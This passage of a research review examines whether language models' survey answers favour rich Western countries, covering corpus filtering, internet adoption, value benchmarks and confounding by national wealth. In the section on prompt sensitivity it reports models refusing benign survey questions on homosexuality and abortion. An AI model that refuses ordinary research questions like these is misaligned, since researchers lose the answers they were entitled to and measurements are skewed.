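The clearest example is WebText, the Reddit-based corpus for GPT-2. A linked page qualified if its Reddit post had at least three "karma" (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes), so Reddit's users selected text that other people wrote. OpenAI gave their choices extra weight in GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that an expanded WebText made up about 4% of the available tokens but 22% of the text used in training. Common Crawl made up 82% of the available tokens and 60% of the training text. Reddit's votes influenced that part too, because OpenAI filtered Common Crawl for pages resembling WebText.

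In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. They could compare these articles because students at different schools write about similar topics, and they could link each school to census data. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from richer, better educated and more urban areas. A student newspaper in a poor rural district was more likely to be filtered out, even though its students were online and writing. The filter also did not reliably separate factual news from unreliable news. It favours many of the same people as unequal internet access does, but through a separate mechanism.

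*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected self-descriptions from 10.3 million websites, in which authors say who they are, what they do and where they live, and passed the sites through ten filters. Some "quality" classifiers selected by topic, so an author's occupation affected whether a page survived. Filters meant to keep only English text sometimes dropped English pages from certain parts of the world. This would remove some of the writing by Indians and Africans that counts by language already fail to show.

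Blocklists of forbidden words, like the one used to filter the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), are cruder. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. A classifier labelled 447,032 documents as African American Language in a version of C4 without the blocklist, and 280,604 in the version with it. The blocklist therefore removed 37% of these documents but only about 8% of all documents.

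No more than 0.2% of the documents in any of the twelve corpora that Deas and colleagues examined were in African American Language. The share was lowest in FineWeb-Edu, at 0.0009%, about a thirtieth of the share in FineWeb, the corpus from which it comes. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a classifier rates as educational. Its makers trained the classifier on ratings by Meta's Llama 3 language model, so an older model's ratings now help determine which text newer models are trained on.

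Deas and colleagues also tested sixteen filters on equal numbers of documents in African American Language and in the English they associate with White Americans. Thirteen filters gave the African American Language documents lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their model of good writing, which is surprising, since few Wikipedia articles contain any African American Language.

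The classifier used in this experiment often mislabelled text as African American Language. When native speakers checked documents it had labelled in C4, they recognised the variety in only 45% of those with the lowest qualifying scores and 23% of those with the highest. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The filter test used high-scoring documents, so some of what the filters marked down was probably junk that a developer would want to remove. The native speakers also judged that about half of the texts that did show features of the variety were unlikely to be by a native speaker; some came from companies' social media accounts. The amount of real African American Language in the corpora is therefore probably even lower than the counts, and the "thirteen of sixteen" result is weaker evidence that filters discriminate against its speakers than it first appears.

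None of this measures opinions. A preference for educated prose could shift the balance of views on divorce in a corpus, but a filter may also remove angry and explicit pages from every side, or keep devout essays because they are well written. To find out how filtering affects the mix of opinions, researchers would have to compare the views stated in the pages a filter keeps with those in the pages it drops.

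Newer multilingual corpora use different selection rules for different languages. For *Apertus* (2025), an open model from Swiss universities, the developers ranked pages in twenty widely used languages by quality and kept the top 10% or 33%. In all other languages, they chose pages at random. Any preference for educated writers in the ranking therefore affects the Danish pages, which had to score in at least the top third for their language, but not the Korean pages, which were chosen at random.

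### How old is the text?

In the argument from adoption, early users matter because they had more time to write. That advantage shrinks if most of the text in a corpus is recent. There are three reasons to think it is: people write more each year as more of them come online, old pages disappear, and the crawls are fairly recent.

FineWeb, for instance, uses crawls from 2013 onwards. A page from 1999 could enter it only if the page was still online fourteen years later. By 2013, most of the world's internet users lived outside rich countries. FineWeb also has more crawls from later years, with eight from 2014 and at least ten from 2019. Each crawl has roughly the same number of English pages, between 170 and 260 million, because its size depends on Common Crawl's capacity, not the size of the web.

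Pew Research Center found in *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were gone ten years later. At a constant rate, half of all pages would disappear in about fourteen and a half years. Common Crawl keeps its old archives, so a deleted page is lost to a corpus only if it disappeared before the crawler first copied it. The loss is therefore greatest for text from the 1990s and early 2000s, when most web users lived in rich countries.

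Common Crawl's statistics show that two crawls a month apart have very little identical content. But the comparison counts a page as different if anything on it has changed, even a date in a corner, so it is weak evidence of when someone wrote the text. The archive has no reliable record of that, and a page from 2025 can contain a novel from 1850.

The make-up of the web changes far more slowly than that of its users. If the newest users had quickly started to write as much as everyone else, English's share of websites should have fallen fast. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts that share at 55.6% in January 2015, 51.2% in 2018 and 63.6% in 2022. By August 2026 it was 49.5%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. The 2022 peak is probably a measurement error, because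 in the same series German falls from 6.0% to 2.0% and then recovers completely. Over the whole period English lost about six points, while hundreds of millions of people in China and India came online.

### How much is a head start worth?

An invented example shows how these factors combine. Countries A and B have 100 million people each. In A, the share of people online rises evenly from 40% in 2000 to 90% in 2025. In B, it rises evenly from nothing in 2010 to 70% in 2025. The average share online in A is 65% over 25 years, and in B it is 35% over 15 years, so the accumulated time online is:

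A: 100 million × 0.65 × 25 = 1,625 million user-years

B: 100 million × 0.35 × 15 = 525 million user-years

A has 1.3 times as many users as B today but 3.1 times as many user-years. If each user-year leaves the same amount of text and a filter keeps B's pages half as often as A's, A will have 6.2 times as much text in the corpus.

The result depends on assumptions that are easy to change. Suppose that half of all text disappears every five years, and then suppose also that each user's output doubles every five years:

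| Assumption | A's text relative to B's | With B's pages kept half as often |
|---|---|---|
| All text survives, and output per user is constant | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Half of all text disappears every five years | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Output per user also doubles every five years | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Only text by today's users counts | 1.3 | 2.6 |

With constant output and the slower rate of loss that Pew's figures imply, the ratio is 2.4. In the third row, the head start multiplies A's text by 1.5 and the filter multiplies it by 2, so the filter matters more. But the factor of 2 is a guess, because the studies of filters compare dialects, schools and topics, and none of the numbers above measures how often a filter keeps one country's pages relative to another's. The example also assumes that users in both countries write the same amount on public pages, the assumption that China's case makes most doubtful.

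The same calculation can be done for real countries and regions by interpolating linearly between their adoption figures for 1996 to 2024. On average, Americans have spent about 19 years online, Chinese people nine and a half, Indians five and people in sub-Saharan Africa three and a half. These differences are large, but much smaller than the differences in the amount of text.

Common Crawl has slightly more pages in Japanese than in Chinese, although China's users have spent far more time online. They accumulated roughly 13 billion user-years, while Japanese speakers would have accumulated only 3.5 billion even if every one of them had been online for all 28 years. Time online therefore can't explain Japanese's larger share, which must come from how much people write on open pages and how much of it the crawler reaches. A late start probably matters more for India and sub-Saharan Africa,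 because their people have spent so little time online, but Tamil's tiny share suggests that it isn't the main cause there either.

### Machine-written and licensed text

Since 2022, a growing share of new web text has come from language models. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. They ran detection programs on every page in their sample and corrected for the programs' mistakes, partly by using older crawls, in which nearly any detection must be a false alarm.

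Machine-written text is more common on English pages than on others, and more common on .com domains than on university and government sites. Its share is 27.5% on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the most-linked. So it is spreading fastest among the small businesses and personal sites that hold most of the archive's pages, where a newcomer to the web would be most likely to start writing. The estimate includes text that a person wrote and a chatbot polished, which may still express the person's views. A page that a chatbot wrote from scratch passes on whatever leanings the chatbot had. The history of who came online affects such a page only through the training data of earlier models.

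Developers also buy text. Reddit sells AI companies access to its archive, and its management told investors in 2026 that the site's conversations are "like oil for the modern internet". Other sellers include news publishers and academic presses, which had large archives long before most people were online. These purchases probably favour rich countries and English, but outsiders can't check because most leading developers don't publish what share of their training text they buy or generate.

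Whether languages are becoming more or less equal depends on the measure. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face each December from 2020 to 2025 for *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026). English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages at the bottom, such as Kuanyama in Namibia and Angola, gained about four. The number of speakers explained only 30% of the variation between languages. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with 31 million, and the researchers attribute much of this pattern to European support for minority languages. The counts show where developers put effort, not how good the models are.

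Burkert and colleagues found the opposite trend in model performance. When models translated a text out of English and back, quality correlated strongly with the language's share of Common Crawl (0.86 with the logarithm of the share), but newer models had narrowed the gap between common and low-resource languages. A model can therefore become fluent in Kinyarwanda even though almost everything in its training data about marriage, God or government was written by people who don't speak it.

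## Whose values do language models express?

To test whether a model's answers are as lopsided as its corpus, most researchers give it survey questions that people in many countries have already answered, then calculate which country's answers are closest to the model's.

### From survey question to similarity score

People in any country answer a question in different ways, and most benchmarks need a distribution of answers from the model too. Researchers can read the probability the model assigns to each option, or ask the question many times and count the replies. They can also ask the model to estimate what percentage of a population would choose each option, although this measures the model's knowledge of people rather than its own position. The simplest method is to record a single answer and treat it like a national average.

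Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, introduced a benchmark called GlobalOpinionQA. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The benchmark has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the WVS and the rest from Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. For each question, the researchers compare the model's distribution of answers, *P*, with a country's distribution, *Q*, by way of the average of the two, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

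distance = √( ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*) )

similarity = 1 − distance

This is the Jensen-Shannon distance, where the sums run over the answer options. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. A country's score is its average similarity over all the questions.

One of the questions asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. Anthropic's model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If every other reply counts as "democracy", then for Americans *P* = (0.0135, 0.9865), *Q* = (0.412, 0.588) and *M* = (0.213, 0.787). The sum for *P* is 0.267 and the sum for *Q* is 0.145. Their average is 0.206, whose square root is 0.454, so the similarity is 1 − 0.454, or about 0.55. The same calculation for Russians gives a similarity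 of 0.22.

A program that answered this question by tossing a coin would score 0.92 with Americans and 0.70 with Russians, far better than the model. The measure penalises a model for overconfidence as well as for favouring the less common answer. Models trained on human feedback tend to put most of their probability on one option, as Durmus and colleagues note, and this lowers their match with nearly every country. Comparing scores between countries is therefore safer than relying on any single score.

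The measure also ignores the order of the options, a weakness that *WorldValuesBench* (2024), a later benchmark, points out. Suppose a model always rates divorce 10 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Its Jensen-Shannon distance from a country where everybody says 9 is the same as from a country where everybody says 1.

### The first comparisons

Durmus and colleagues tested one model, an Anthropic assistant pretrained mostly on English text and trained with human feedback mainly from North Americans. By default, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

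Adding "How would someone from Russia respond to this question?" made the model's answers most similar to Russian ones overall, but sometimes the answers were caricatures. About 31% of both Russians and Americans say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model chose that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked about Russians. It gave "morally acceptable", which 42.1% of Russians choose, a probability of 0.5%.

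In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey and sampled 1,000 answers to each, about as many as a national survey collects. They compared these with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries and territories on 262 variables. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. They were farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

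They then checked whether GPT's answers match a country's less closely when that country's culture is less like America's. Across the 49 countries with a published score for cultural distance from the United States, the correlation was −0.70. This is the study's best-known result, but it adds less than it seems to, because the distance scores themselves come from WVS answers. If GPT's answers are close to American ones, a strong negative correlation is nearly bound to follow.

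The researchers' other tests don't depend on the WVS. In one, they gave GPT three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and had it pick the two that belong together. People in Western countries more often pair things of the same kind (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often pair things that are used together (hair and shampoo). GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

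*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023, later extended to newer models) placed five OpenAI models on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The researchers asked each model the map's ten questions and compared its position with those of 107 countries and territories. Four of the models answered under ten different wordings of the instructions. All five models were on the self-expression side of the map, but their positions differed on the traditional-secular axis. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average. The researchers saw no trend over the four years between the first model and the last.

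GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20 on the map, and farthest from Jordan, at 4.10. The United States isn't among the three nearest countries for any of the four models whose neighbours the paper lists. The models therefore seem to resemble northern Europe and the smaller English-speaking countries more than the United States. However, the instructions told the model that it was "an average human being". A model that portrayed such a person accurately would land in the middle of the map, so the result may partly reflect a mistaken idea of the average human as well as the model's own default answers.

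Next, the researchers told the models which country the imaginary respondent was born and lived in. The table shows how far GPT-4o's answers were from each country's real position, with and without that information:

| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
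| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

Naming the country improved GPT-4o's match for 71% of countries and territories, and for up to 81% with the other models, but it made some of the best matches much worse. For example, GPT-4o's answers were close to those of Finns by default, and moved further away when it was asked to answer as a Finn.

### Newer models, including Chinese and European ones

Nearly all the early evidence came from American models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models from American companies with ten from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. The models answered a questionnaire about moral intuitions and 19 WVS questions on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty are justifiable. The researchers compared each model's pattern of ratings with the patterns of individual Chinese and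 American respondents.

Every model that could be scored answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, average similarity (on a scale from −1 to 1) was 0.30 higher with Americans, and a model's country of origin changed this gap by only 0.03. Telling a model that it was a Chinese national narrowed the gap only slightly.

A handful of questions accounted for much of the gap. The models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and claiming benefits without entitlement as less justifiable. On the moral questionnaire, the gap came from items about care and harm. That questionnaire separates the two nations poorly, since even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. The models' answers were also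 closer to the Americans, but by a much wider margin. The study compares only two countries, so a model that is closer to Americans than to Chinese people could still be closer to Swedes than to either.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about Chinese models. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports that two Chinese models, prompted in Chinese with statements from debates, reflected Chinese values in aggregate, while two American models prompted in English reflected American ones. It used the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which include individualism, respect for hierarchy and indulgence. But one of the Chinese models, DeepSeek, diverged from Chinese scores and scored highest of all the models on indulgence. The paper still treats both Chinese models as valid perspectives on Chinese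 culture, so it is hard to see what result would have counted as a mismatch. According to Haslett and colleagues, an earlier study by Liu and colleagues (2024) found American models individualist and Chinese ones collectivist, but its only human sample was 30 Chinese students. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites a test by Masoud and colleagues in which GPT-4, an American model, matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones on Hofstede's questionnaire.

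These studies disagree partly because they ask about different things. A model can give American answers about sex and Chinese answers about long-term planning. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that grouping countries by one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions predicted their grouping on all six little better than chance, for real survey data as well as for models. In Johnson's example from the WVS, PaLM's answers on whether people would object to homosexual neighbours were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and farthest from those of the Netherlands.

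In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, the widest recent study of European opinion, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the French company Mistral and China's DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. The survey interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. To score how closely a model's answer matches a person's, the study divides the distance between the two answers by the number of options and subtracts the result from 1, so a one-step difference on a five-point question lowers the score by 0.2.

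The models matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, with Scandinavia and central Europe generally above the Balkans and the Baltic states. This order was broadly the same across the ten models, whichever country a model came from. Europeans who were richer, better educated or less religious also matched better. The differences are modest, however. Sweden and Bulgaria are 0.09 apart, less than half a step on a five-point question.

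The models' overall scores, which range from 0.58 to 0.75, are a weaker guide to their values. The two highest scores belong to Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which often choose the middle of the scale, and a middle answer is never very far from anyone's.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four models on the Inglehart-Welzel questions for 40 countries. They asked each model to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option, first for "a population of adults" and then for the population of a named country. Here is the average distance between the estimates and the countries' latest survey results:

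| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 |

The average country is 0.40 from the centre of the map on this scale, which differs from the one Tao and colleagues used. When no country was specified, all four models therefore did worse than guessing the centre every time. Their answers for an unspecified population were still off-centre in 2026.

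Naming the country cut the error by between 61% and 71%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o in the earlier study. Some of the difference may come from asking for percentages instead of a single answer, but the newer models do seem to contain a good deal of information about national opinion. Even with the country named, Claude, GPT and Qwen still placed countries too far towards self-expression, though Gemini did not. The estimates were best for Iran and worst for Thailand, and four of the five worst were for countries in East and Southeast Asia.

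It is unclear whether the pattern has weakened, because nobody has put the same questions in the same way to a 2022 model and a 2026 one. Models have probably become better at describing other countries' values when asked. But their default answers show no clear sign of having moved away from the values of rich Western countries, and models from Chinese and European companies mostly share this lean.

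### Do the answers depend on how one asks?

Khan and colleagues gave 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or having the model reply with an option's number instead of its words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation among countries' answers to the same questions, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

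They found similar instability in a task with no mention of values. The models compared job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Requiring a model to explain its reasoning before giving a rating changed the ratings a great deal, and so did calling it a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving people in one country or another, and reported that it values lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries, using a four-point scale that forced a preference and had no option for valuing lives equally. GPT-4o again favoured some countries, but when they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time.

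They also tested whether models can take on a country's views, and got worse results than Tao or Daryani and their colleagues. Models told to answer as people from a given country were about six times as far from real respondents as the countries were from one another. After the researchers optimised the prompt, the models were still almost twice as far. Part of this gap probably arises because a model that must choose one option will miss a national average that falls between two options, even when it picks the country's most common answer.

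Multiple-choice questions may give a misleading picture of a model's values. *Calibrated to Whom?* cites work by Röttger and colleagues (2024) showing that a model's forced choices can differ from what it writes when it can answer freely. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the probabilities an assistant assigns to the answer options often don't match the answer it then writes, which is a problem for any benchmark that relies on those probabilities. The same paper cites evidence that models react to changes in wording that don't affect human answers.

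Wightman and colleagues avoided part of this problem by taking the answers from the text the models wrote, and still found that the answers leaned towards richer and more western parts of Europe. But they asked for a number on a scale, so they didn't test open conversation. The percentages a model states may be steadier than its single choices. Daryani and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which such estimates correlated above 0.96 between original and reworded prompts.

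Refusals cause a different kind of error, because models refuse some questions much more often than others. When Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, for *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, it refused all thirty versions of the questions on homosexuality and abortion. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no usable answer in about a fifth of its attempts at the European questions. Researchers usually drop the affected questions or models, which removes some of the topics on which countries differ most.

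### Memorised surveys and untranslatable questions

The WVS has been public for decades, so its questions and published results are almost certainly in the training data. A model might reproduce Jordan's survey results without being able to predict Jordanians' views on new questions. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) gives some reason for concern. In its experiments, models' answers diverged from people's when small wording changes greatly altered the meaning of psychological questions. Different models also gave very different answers to newly written questions.

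Memorisation is a serious problem for results that depend on naming a country, such as the accurate placements by the four models of 2026. It is a much weaker explanation of the default lean. A model that had learned every country's results by heart would still need some reason to answer like a Finn when nobody had mentioned Finland. The European Social Survey offers a partial check, since researchers have used it less often to test models, and it shows a similar lean. (It has published its results since the early 2000s, though, so models have probably read about it as well.)

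The survey questions themselves may not measure the same thing in every country, a problem that predates language models. In "Most people can be trusted", respondents might take "most people" to mean strangers in one country and neighbours in another. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Alemán and Woods, who concluded that the WVS value scales allow meaningful comparison only among advanced post-industrial democracies. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark in English and Russian, does not place models on a map of countries because its scores are shares of a model's responses, which are in different units from the statistical factor scores used as countries' coordinates.

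This objection weakens any precise statement about how far a model's answers are from those of people in Ethiopia or Jordan. It matters less for comparisons of answers to single questions, such as those by Durmus and colleagues or Haslett and colleagues, though even these assume that translation kept the meaning. It affects the results within Europe least, because 21 of the 47 questions come from a values questionnaire that has done better in tests of comparability between countries.

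### Which differences are larger than the noise?

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the study by Tao and colleagues with twelve models and set out to measure how much of the result was noise. Most of their models were small and open, and all the questions were in English. They used thirty versions of the instructions, in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, and also repeated one version ten times. For each model and question they calculated

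noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers when the prompt stays the same, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the thirty versions, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map but barely moved another model.

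Despite its name, σ_culture is the spread between models, not countries, so a ratio above 1 means that answers to a question can't reliably distinguish one model from another. They may still distinguish a model from a distant country. Ten of the twelve models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten were on the self-expression side under neutral instructions. The friendly and combative tones moved them further in that direction on average.

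GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland, 0.21 from Andorra and 4.10 from Jordan. If a change of tone can move a model by one or two units, the order of the nearest countries is meaningless, and so are most rankings of one model as more Western than another. But the difference between Finland and Jordan is too large for a change of tone to explain, and it recurs with other questionnaires, other ways of recording answers and models from several countries. The evidence therefore still supports a general lean towards rich, self-expressive Western countries, at least for default answers to survey questions in English. It does not support the claim that models hold specifically American values, because few studies show a closer match with the United States than with northern Europe or Australia.

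Even the closest country may be a poor match. In the study by Atari and colleagues, GPT's answers lay outside the human range on two of the survey's twenty main dimensions of variation. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, two small Qwen models scored as more secular than any of the 88 countries charted. Four other models, including GPT-4o, always rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 10, the maximum. A country could average 10 only if every person in it gave that answer. Some of these extreme positions arise because a model repeats one answer where a population would give many, but that lack of disagreement also makes the models different from every country in the survey.

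## Does online presence explain which countries and groups a model matches?

If the history of the internet gave models their values, models should match countries with more text online better than countries with less. Within a country, they should agree most with the kinds of people who came online early and wrote a great deal, who were disproportionately educated, well-off and male. The evidence on countries mostly fits this prediction, but it would look much the same if national wealth were the real cause. The evidence on individuals is mixed, since models match educated and well-off Europeans better than others but also match women slightly better than men.

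### Websites and errors about a country

Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) reported the most direct test in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*. They had two OpenAI models, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, answer 94 questions from the World Values Survey as citizens of 21 countries. They paired each country with one language, such as Nigeria with Hausa and Zimbabwe with Shona, and mostly chose languages spoken largely in one country. Native speakers compared each translated questionnaire with the English one. The human answers came from 29,590 people the survey had interviewed in these languages.

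The researchers averaged three replies to each question and compared the result, *m*, with the survey average, *s*. They counted an error whenever

|*m* − *s*| ≥ 0.5 × *s*

A country's error rate is the percentage of questions on which the model made such an error. Kazemi and colleagues compared these rates with each language's share of the world's websites. They used the logarithm of the share because the shares range from 49.7% for English to 0.0001% for Hausa and Shona.

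This one number accounted for 72% of the variation in error rates for GPT-4-turbo and 44% for GPT-4o. Error rates were more than five times as high for the languages with the fewest websites as for those with the most. Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan were among the countries where the models did worst.

This study only tested models imitating people on request. A model trained on little text by Nigerians will probably imitate them badly. But the argument about internet history also assumes that a model sounds like the people who wrote most of its training text when the prompt doesn't name anyone to imitate, and the study included no such prompt.

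With only 21 countries, the estimates are imprecise. The standard formula for correlations gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 72% for the 44% estimate, and about 43% to 88% for the 72% estimate.

Kazemi and colleagues called their 50% threshold arbitrary and tried others. The link between the number of websites and the models' error rates grew stronger up to a threshold of about 60% and then weakened. At 10%, the models had high error rates for nearly every language, so the number of websites made less difference.

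A more serious problem is that the threshold for an error depends on the survey average. Suppose people in one country rate divorce 2 on average, on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), and people in another rate it 8. If the model answers one point too high in both cases, only the first counts as an error. In the second country, only an answer of 4 or lower would count, and no answer could be too high. The same size of miss is therefore more likely to count as an error in countries that condemn what the survey asks about. Ethical norms was one of three topics in particular on which languages with few websites had higher error rates (the others were security and political culture), so some of the fivefold gap may come from how the formula counts errors.

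The choice of languages also affects the result. The researchers left out Mandarin because the Chinese questionnaire lacked 18 questions. In an earlier version of the analysis, with fewer questions and a different definition of error, Mandarin had more errors than its number of websites predicted, and it tied with Indonesian for the highest error rate among well-resourced languages. The researchers blame censorship, state media and spam in the Chinese training text. They may well be right, but if so, the kind of text matters as well as the amount, and the published correlation omits the largest case that shows this. The correlation also weakened when they removed English, Spanish and Portuguese, which people in many countries write.

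OpenAI's own decisions about data and training, rather than the web's history, must account for most of the difference between the two models. OpenAI released them about six months apart, and the web's mix of languages can't have changed much in that time. Yet the gap in error rates between languages with few websites and those with many shrank by 10 percentage points, partly because GPT-4o did worse than its predecessor on some well-resourced languages, especially American English.

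### Is it the internet or wealth?

Kazemi and colleagues warn that they did not control for GDP per capita or for cultural similarity to wealthy countries. This matters a lot in their sample because the eight languages with the fewest websites represent India, Myanmar, Kenya, the Philippines, Tajikistan, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, none of which is rich. The languages representing the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea all have more websites. Plotting the results against income might therefore produce a graph much like the published one.

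The obvious remedy is a regression that includes both internet use and income, but nobody appears to have published one for the match between countries' values and a model's default answers. The nearest substitute is a study of climate opinion, *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026). For each of 125 countries, four models estimated the share of compatriots that people think would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. The researchers took the correct figures from the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022.

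The models made smaller errors about countries with more internet users. Internet use explained between 8% and 24% of the variance in errors, depending on the model, and GDP per capita explained between 11% and 27%. But these figures come from separate regressions, so they count whatever the two variables have in common twice. A partial correlation removes the overlap. If *r*(EI) is the correlation of errors with internet use, *r*(EG) that of errors with GDP, and *r*(IG) that of internet use with GDP, then the correlation of errors with internet use among equally rich countries is

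( *r*(EI) − *r*(EG) · *r*(IG) ) / √( (1 − *r*(EG)²)(1 − *r*(IG)²) )

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the strongest pattern, *r*(EI) is −0.49 and *r*(EG) is −0.52. If internet use and GDP per capita correlate at 0.7 across these countries, the partial correlation controlling for GDP is −0.21. If they correlate at 0.8, it is −0.14. With 125 countries, the first result would be statistically significant by the usual test and the second would not. Both assumptions are plausible, so even the strongest published correlation could mostly reflect income.

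A shortage of training text may not have caused these errors. In the fullest version of the task, the prompt supplied national statistics, including how many people were themselves willing to pay. When Powdthavee and Geiger attached the wrong countries' names to the statistics, the models' errors changed by less than a percentage point. The models evidently relied on the numbers in the prompt and hardly at all on what they had learned about each country.

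For *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four models predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 WVS respondents in 64 countries from facts such as their income and health. The predictions were less accurate for countries with less internet use, lower GDP per capita and lower human development. The researchers plotted each of these separately, so the plots can't show whether internet use is related to accuracy independently of wealth and development. After the researchers adjusted for respondents' personal characteristics, Claude 3.5 Haiku's remaining errors had almost no relation to any of the three.

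The larger errors in poor countries may have another cause. All the models did worst on people who were very dissatisfied with their lives. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also fitted ordinary regressions to the survey data, without any web text, and these did worst on the same people, although less markedly. Countries with many dissatisfied people, such as Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, would therefore tend to produce larger errors whatever text a model had learned from.

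Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, compared value match with web content and GDP in the same sample. They gave Hofstede's questionnaire to five American and five Chinese models and told each model to answer as an average person from one of 20 countries. They scored each country as

(distance of the country's real scores from the 20-country average) / (distance of the models' scores from the country's real scores)

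A model that gave the 20-country average every time would score 1 for each country. The models scored 1.99 for the United States, 1.13 for Germany, and barely above 1 for Japan, India and Spain. For the other fifteen countries they scored below 1, which means they did worse than if they had ignored the country's name and given the average. The lowest score was 0.59, for Bangladesh.

These scores correlated strongly with the share of web content in a country's main language, and also with GDP. But the United States is far ahead of the other countries on all three measures, and one extreme case can produce a strong correlation even if there is no pattern among the other nineteen. GDP here means the total size of the economy, which is a poor measure of how rich its people are. Only China helps to separate the two explanations. It has a huge economy but a small share of web content, and its score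 was only 0.87, so web content predicted its score better than GDP did. But China is only one country, and the Chinese-made models also matched the United States better than they matched China, even though their developers had good reason to collect Chinese text.

Unlike these studies, which tell the model which country to consider, *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) gave five models World Values Survey questions without naming a country. WEIRD is psychologists' acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and the study scored countries separately on each part. GPT-3.5 matched WEIRD societies best, particularly on "Western" and "democratic". If only wealth mattered, "rich" should have stood out instead. Japan and South Korea help separate these traits, because they are rich and democratic but do not count as Western in this scheme.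 Still, most rich countries in the sample are also democratic and well educated, so the scores for the five parts can't be independent.

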